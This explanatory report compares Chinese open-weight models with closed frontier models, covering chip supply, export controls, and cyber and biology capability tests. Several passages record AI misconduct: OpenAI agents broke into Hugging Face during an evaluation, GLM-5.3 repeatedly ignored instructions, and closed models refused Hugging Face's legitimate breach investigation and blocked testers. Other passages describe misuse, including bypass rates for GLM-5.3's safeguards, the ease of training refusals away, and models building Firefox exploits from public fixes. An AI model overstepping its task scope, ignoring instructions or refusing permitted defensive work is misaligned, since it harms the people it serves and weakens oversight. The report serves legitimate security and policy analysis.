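Competition within China is another possible cause. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, compared with a handful in the United States. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0.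 Gul says Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

In the simple model, more developers mean a smaller T. If five companies each release a major model every six months at random times, one arrives every five or six weeks on average. Less time then passes between open-weight records, which lowers the average lag even if no developer's best release gets any closer to the frontier. Having more developers also makes a forecast less vulnerable to one company's bad luck.

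But Gul's evidence is mostly about popularity, and people choose models on OpenRouter partly for their price. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in 2026 came from a much smaller group, mainly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Outsiders have also questioned how far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips, as the company claims.

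### Chips and data centres

China's shortage of advanced chips is the main reason to expect a lasting or growing gap. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the centre's capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the electrical power of the machines inside. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings.

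Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation at the Horinger site. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The site's total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of 3% to 12%. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

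The comparison covers one site in each country. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. The size of a company's largest data centre is also a poor guide to the quality of its models. In July, Kimi K3 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Grok 4.5, whose developer owns Colossus 2.

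National production is a better measure, and it is even less favourable to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Together, these changes would only about halve Nvidia's overall advantage.

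Electricity is China's strong point, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that the country's rapid construction of power plants could help narrow the gap with the US. This will matter more once Chinese developers have enough chips to use the power.

So far the leading Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign hardware. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that China had remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were decisive for Kimi K3. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), a White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia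 chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

The forecast of 2.8 million was out of date within a month. Since 19 November the United States has required a licence for data centres abroad that provide Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That many chips can run several copies of Kimi K3, but they are less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. To get 15,000 H100s without a licence, a developer would have to spread them over at least 20 sites, and slow links between the sites would hamper training.

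The United States could also loosen its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help its developers close the gap. Forecasts that rely on the chip shortage therefore depend partly on American policy.

More computing power may also speed up research. According to Anthropic's internal index, which Benaich cites, Claude led 26% of the company's measured work on model development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though researchers still set and supervise the tasks. If this trend continues, the companies with the best models and the most chips will improve fastest, and the lag will grow in months as well as points. Chinese developers can also automate some of their research, but they have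 fewer chips and, for the most part, weaker models to do it with.

### The delays reported in November

In late November, several articles reported delays to the next Chinese flagship models. Most trace back to one Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times carried. Constantin summarised it the same day, and KIberblick drew on it a day later through the German site heise, which had also used The Information. All the informants are anonymous.

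Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had missed the date. One of them blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. The same person, the only source for the 2027 date, said the new chip rule could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it can hardly explain why Z.ai missed November.

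Moonshot's next major model was never likely to arrive in 2026, because the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and six months after Kimi K3 is January 2027. Reuters' sources say the interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad, which would move Kimi K4 to mid-2027 or later. A partial loss would presumably cause a shorter delay. Moonshot is now trying harder to rent computing power in Europe, and it intends to ask chipmakers in China for supplies. Z.ai is less exposed to such a loss because it has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

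These reports led to a new forecast that the gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, forecasts that the American lead will grow to nine months, from between three and six, as the United States restricts smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time.

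The lag could reach nine months even without a collapse of Chinese AI. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 105 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and no better open-weight model appears, the lag, counted daily, will reach nine months around 22 April 2027. GLM-5.5 could still prevent that if it arrives in the first quarter, Z.ai publishes its weights, and it beats K3.1 Pro. A strong open-weight release from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Xiaomi could also prevent it.

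## Tests of cyber and biological capability in downloadable models

In 2026, open-weight models were roughly as capable at cyber attacks as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June that Anthropic makes available only to some users. Researchers know much less about the biological capability of open-weight models, and the largest public laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

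### The British study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each checking a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security can usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 suit people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 call for three to ten years, and 8 call for more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates.

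GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. V4 Pro, released in April, did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, in November. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was on par with the February models at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest level has so few tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

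The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British and American institutes later used to test Kimi K3. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. The best closed models at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

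V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. Closed models had therefore passed V4 Pro's level at least seven months earlier, so AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag understates the gap on this test.

AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to carry out the next step, or it may have failed to follow its plan. The difference matters for predicting later models because Z.ai and Moonshot spent the following months training their models on long tasks, which could improve planning without improving hacking skills.

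In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The new estimated lag is shorter, but the two ranges overlap, and the new one comes from only two models. AISI has published only the range for 2025, so outsiders can't check how much of the change depends on which models it chose.

### What an attempt costs

A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so the real costs may differ.

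An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one run with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. But if V4 Pro always stalls at the same step, repeating the attempt won't help.

Longer attempts may help more than repeated ones. Lyptus Research rated models by the length of the cyber tasks they can manage, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus also found that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress. It estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. An attacker who spends the savings from a cheap open-weight model on more tokens could therefore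 close the whole gap, if the model gains as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did.

### Whether open-weight models repeated the jump of April 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had ever seen. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a cyber version of its capabilities index, using a modified form of the general index's method. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend on this index.

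Open-weight models seem to have reached Mythos Preview's level before March 2027. If they had stayed four to seven months behind the trend line, they would have needed 11 to 14 months, reaching that level between March and June 2027.

Kimi K3 did not reach the frontier in July. It completed The Last Ones once, but UK AISI and CAISI note that four publicly released closed models had already done so. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

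GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was a larger step. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it in October and found it more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This agrees with the rise in Z.ai's own scores. The security firm Irregular set the model 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder attackers but also pose a risk to ordinary users.

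Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Counting back from August, that means January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview became public. But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Both can be right, because GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack by itself, as Mythos Preview can, but succeeds less often.

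The clearest evidence came on 8 December, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones, including antivirus software that runs during the attack. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, but neither model got through the hardest network.

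Ten attempts are too few to rank two models with such similar results. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so K3.1 Pro could be somewhat better than Mythos 5 or a good deal worse. The result still shows that a model anyone can download sometimes completes an attack that the best closed models in June also completed only sometimes. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, a lag of four to five months. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same, while openly available models have become more capable.

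*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, a success rate of three in ten raises the total cost per success to about $140. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, so much of the model's skill probably comes from general training in programming and long tasks.

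| Open-weight model | Test | Tester | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | AISI | at least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | AISI | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | several cyber tests | CAISI | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | index of about fifteen tests | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | three new simulated networks | AISI | 4 to 5 |

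These lags show no clear trend. Long attacks gave open-weight models their worst results in July but one of their better results in December. The networks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that GLM-5.2 had been held back more by poor planning than by a lack of hacking knowledge.

### Attacks built from Firefox's own fixes

A simulated network may be easier to attack than software people use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla's security fixes appear in Firefox's public code before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix and attack users who haven't received the update.

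GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The attacks let a web page read files on the computer of anyone who opened it, with no further click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

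The whole project cost more than $100,000, of which the six attacks accounted for only about $6,000. Much of the rest went on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. The $1,000 per attack is therefore the cost of one more attack once the preparation is done. A criminal starting from nothing would pay more for the first attack, but wouldn't need to meet a researcher's standards.

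The six successes were also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied partly on the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on them. They don't regard these failures as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks might succeed with a more capable model or better instructions.

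Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The Firefox result is not directly comparable to GLM-5.3's perfect record, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes for each version and needed only one that it could use.

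Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the work. They could have monitored for misuse even though the weights were public. But an attacker blocked by every host could still run the model on private machines. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, makes this easier. A developer argues on jyn.dev that almost anyone with some savings could run it day and night.

### Biology

AI models outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests don't measure manual skill or show whether a beginner would know what to ask. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

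The trial had strong safeguards against biased analysis: the researchers registered their plans in advance, including the statistical analysis, and had independent judges assess the results. The trial is the largest public one of its kind.

The trial is still too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and half the people without AI help completed the tasks. By a standard calculation, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI help raised the success rate to about 72%. If only 5% succeeded without help, AI would have to raise the rate to about 20%. The trial would probably miss a doubling from 5% to 10%, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

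The trial also provides little evidence about the models people could download by the end of 2026. By then the Kimi models had passed GPT-5, one of the best closed models of summer 2025, on Epoch AI's general index. Later models may explain a procedure better or notice a beginner's mistake sooner. But if poor manual skill held the participants back, a more knowledgeable model would help less than its test scores suggest. The results for novices also don't apply to trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and may need different help.

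Direct tests of open-weight models measure biology capability only roughly. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on biology but did not check whether its answers were correct.

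This evidence is too thin to estimate the lag in months for biology as firmly as for cyber. Neither test showed whether a person could use the answers in a laboratory. A trial like Hong and colleagues' that gave one group a current open-weight model with its refusals removed would come much closer to measuring the risk of publishing such a model.

### The preparation window

Mythos Preview was a real test of AISI's idea that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders in April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 became available to download about five months later.

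Mozilla used the time to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to more capable models and partly to Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their reports.

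Few organisations can respond as fast as Mozilla. After a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a fix, and then users have to install it. Five months may be plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but far too little for a hospital's old equipment.

The Epoch AI experiment shows a weakness in the plan even for Firefox. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but GLM-5.3 could work from the public code without them. Defenders may have months before attackers can find an unknown flaw, but they can have less than two days once a fix is public.

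Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose Mozilla publishes fixes at random times and includes each one in the next weekly update. An attack that takes 48 hours to build from a published fix would be ready before the update for 71% of fixes, and one that takes 12 hours would be ready for 93%. With daily updates, the 48-hour attack would never be ready in time, and the 12-hour attack would be ready for half of the fixes. Real users are more exposed, because fixes may spend time in test versions first and not everyone installs updates immediately.

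Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally discuss changes in public. It may not protect closed software for long either, since Mythos Preview has already built exploits from Windows updates without the source code.

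A successful preparation window can temporarily make the patch gap more dangerous. As defenders find more flaws with a closed model, they publish more repairs, and each repair gives anyone with a model like GLM-5.3 a clue to the flaw it fixes. This is a reason to update faster rather than leave flaws in place, because an attacker's model may eventually find them anyway.

Who benefits also depends on who has access. The essay on jyn.dev praises Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, for the work they funded, but notes that both companies have since sold them as products. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software may not be able to pay for the next head start.

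### Defenders who use open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help.

An investigator has to study attack code, which looks much like what an attacker does, so safeguards strict enough to stop the attacker can also stop the investigator. Similarly, SaferAI's testers couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with Opus 4.7 because it refused so consistently. An open-weight model also lets a company examine stolen passwords and customer records without sending them to another company.

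Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Delangue's argument is strongest where one organisation can protect many others at once, as Mozilla does when it updates Firefox, and weak where thousands of organisations each have to repair their own systems.

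Closed developers could meet much of the need by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions of their models, as Glasswing did, without giving attackers the same help. But a company would need to arrange access before a break-in and trust the developer with its data. This was particularly awkward for Hugging Face, because the attack had come from one of the developers it might have asked for help.

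The Hugging Face episode shows that GLM-5.2 was useful in an emergency when the alternatives refused, but not that publishing a much stronger model would help defenders more than attackers. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Anthropic sells a closed alternative and Hugging Face depends on open models, so both have a commercial interest in this question. Ament and colleagues, who showed how cheaply GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, make no claim about which side gains more overall.

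## GLM-5.3's delayed weights and the safeguards that survive publication

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. The model card contains no evidence that Z.ai's hardening during those weeks worked, and a competitor later found the published model's safeguards easy to get around. Moonshot instead removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which seems to have lowered the model's score by two tasks on a test of about 21. Research on small models gives some reason to prefer Moonshot's approach, but most of it concerns biology, where filtering is probably easier than in programming.

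### From announcement to download

Z.ai began offering GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August. Axios reported that the company would use the next two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, while selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

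Z.ai had trained for only some of the growth in GLM-5.3's cyber ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai added data and practice tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model got better at finding flaws, as planned, but its score at exploiting them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended.

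Post-training on this scale makes such side effects likely. Z.ai needed more practice tasks than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build many of them and used automatic graders to score the model's attempts. It counted a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai also checked for attempts to collect the reward without doing the work. But these checks cover only whether the model did the task, and a model can do a task properly while learning something its developer didn't want it to learn.

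The weights came out on the evening of 28 August, according to Phoenix's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), exactly two weeks after the launch. Z.ai had released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash a day earlier.

GLM-5.3's two-week delay is not long for a Chinese release. Moonshot took 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights and 12 for K3.1 Pro's. Still, in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), Cornelißen, who runs the German site KIberblick, considers the delay the real news because Z.ai usually publishes quickly and gave cyber ability as its reason for waiting.

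### Finding flaws and exploiting them

By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws but far worse at exploiting them. CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are percentages, and ExploitGym scores are the number of tasks solved out of 869.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
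| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores under Claude Fable 5 "with fallback", while DeepLearning.AI's article attributes them to Mythos 5. The article is probably right. In Moonshot's tests of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable refused. Fable probably refuses many requests to write attack code, so its ExploitBench score with fallback should be closer to Opus 4.8's 40%, and the listed 78% would be surprisingly high.

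GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 percentage points on CyberGym is too small to matter. The test has 1,507 tasks and Z.ai ran each one once, so the lead is about ten tasks, and chance alone can easily move a score by a point. All the models in the table score within eight points of each other on CyberGym, whereas their ExploitBench scores are spread over more than fifty.

The ExploitGym results can also mislead, because Z.ai set the limits in hours and adjusted them for each model's usual speed, which it assumed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore generate roughly 830,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 needed the full six hours to generate as many. With about equal numbers of tokens, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70. GLM-5.3 is clearly better, but its score is 1.5 times Kimi K3's in this comparison, compared with three times in the two-hour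 row.

Against an older closed model the gap in exploitation nearly disappears. In Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

### What the two weeks changed

Phoenix reports that Z.ai's Li Zixuan described the delay as two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card released with the weights has long notes on how Z.ai tested the model's abilities, but no results for refusals, resistance to misuse or anything else the company might have hardened. Its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the same ones Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the hardening did not change the model's hacking ability, or Z.ai did not repeat the tests on the version it published.

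In a discussion on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, one user complained that the model refused more often than GLM-5.2 and that its refusals used "exactly the same language and reasoning" as Claude's. This is an anecdote, and the refusals could have come from Claude's answers in the training data as easily as from two weeks of safety work. Another user replied that this was "not an issue at all" for open-weight models.

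A month after publication, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while none worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the Claude models had service-level protection that a downloaded model can't have. But even at the lowest rate, GLM-5.3's published safeguards failed in most attempts. No host stopped Epoch AI's researchers when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in the autumn.

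Outsiders can't tell from this whether Z.ai's hardening had no effect or improved a model that had been even easier to misuse. To show which, Z.ai would have to publish results from the same misuse test for the 14 August and 28 August versions. Cornelißen also concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the delay achieved.

The partners' early access may have helped more than the hardening did. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan code for the maintainers of open-source projects. Each flaw repaired before 28 August left attackers with one fewer to use, regardless of what the published model would refuse to do. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, and Anthropic's partners had had Mythos Preview for five months.

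### Brockman's warning and the case for publishing

On 17 August, when Z.ai had not yet released the weights, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills equal or close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI sells closed models and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact makes his prediction wrong.

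Z.ai defended publication by writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield". It argued that attackers can already study open-source software, so the people who maintain that software need equally good tools. That supports giving maintainers access to the model, which Z.ai had already begun to do through its own service. Publishing the weights as well requires a further reason, such as a defender's need to keep data private or to avoid a host that might refuse requests. Hugging Face's investigation in July gave an example of both.

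DeepLearning.AI's article favours publication and suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It notes that in UK AISI and CAISI's test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the worst outcome. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark when Z.ai ran it, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's failure is little evidence that GLM-5.3 would also fail.

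The argument widened beyond cyber defence in the autumn. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power. Someone could accept Brockman's prediction in full and still agree with her if they thought a few companies controlling AI was worse than more hacking.

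The best evidence against the warnings came from Lambert, who wrote on 6 October, 39 days after publication, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the idea that publication would cause immediate, visible harm, but it is weaker evidence about harm in general. A criminal who runs the model privately leaves no record with any developer, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote a piece of attack code. Serious attacks can also take longer than 39 days to prepare and discover.

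Cornelißen makes a more modest argument, that publication lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines imply. The full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most compressed version needs 217. Anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. But Cornelißen also notes that nobody can cut off a model that its user hosts, so the argument holds only for attackers whom a hosting company would not have caught and banned.

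### Moonshot's cut

Moonshot noticed the same side effect in October. As the company scaled up post-training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the data for an intermediate training stage and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

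The company measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and passes if it manages to run arbitrary code on the target within three attempts.

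The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the extra training enabled the model to solve twelve more tasks than Kimi K3, and removing the security data reduced that lead to ten.

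A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. If the removal had no effect and the six failures fell at random between the two versions, one version would still beat the other by at least two tasks about two thirds of the time. The removal may well have had a real effect, since Moonshot knew which data it was taking out, but this test can't establish how large it was. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the effect, because a less reliable model can still pass on the second or third try.

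The 81% isn't a general success rate for attacks. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required running arbitrary code, but never managed to run any in the British and American test. Moonshot's tasks must be considerably easier, perhaps because of the hints.

Moonshot explained its choice by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI later found the model roughly level with Mythos 5 from June. That fits Moonshot's claim fairly well, except that Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 available to everyone.

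This exception shows that the principle is flawed, because an attacker who can't use Mythos 5 gains a great deal from an open-weight model of the same ability, even though the frontier hasn't moved. A stricter rule would compare the new model with what attackers can already use freely. On Moonshot's test, the released K3.1 Pro narrowly meets that rule too, because it solved one task fewer than V4.1 Flash, which people could already download. The uncut version would have solved one more. With margins of a single task, the test can't reliably show whether either version meets the rule.

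Moonshot made its model somewhat less useful to defenders, who also write exploits. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company still argues open models improve security, for example by helping organisations inspect old, neglected software. The loss can't be large if the model still solves 17 of 21 tasks. It is unclear whether the removal also reduced general programming ability. K3.1 Pro did very well on coding tests, but Maier's account includes no coding scores for the version before the removal.

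### Protections that do not travel with the weights

Z.ai's service-level safeguards did not cover the copies of GLM-5.3 that people downloaded from 28 August onward, but the company kept a little control through the licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a safety review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. In effect, Z.ai is asking the largest cloud companies to supply the service-level safeguards that it no longer can. The requirement does not apply to small hosts, which are more likely to have weak monitoring, or to people who run the model themselves. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without this requirement.

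Refusals remain in a model's published weights, but researchers have found them easy to train away. This is because refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses an ability and leaves the ability in place. Removing a refusal takes far less effort than training a model to have an ability it never had.

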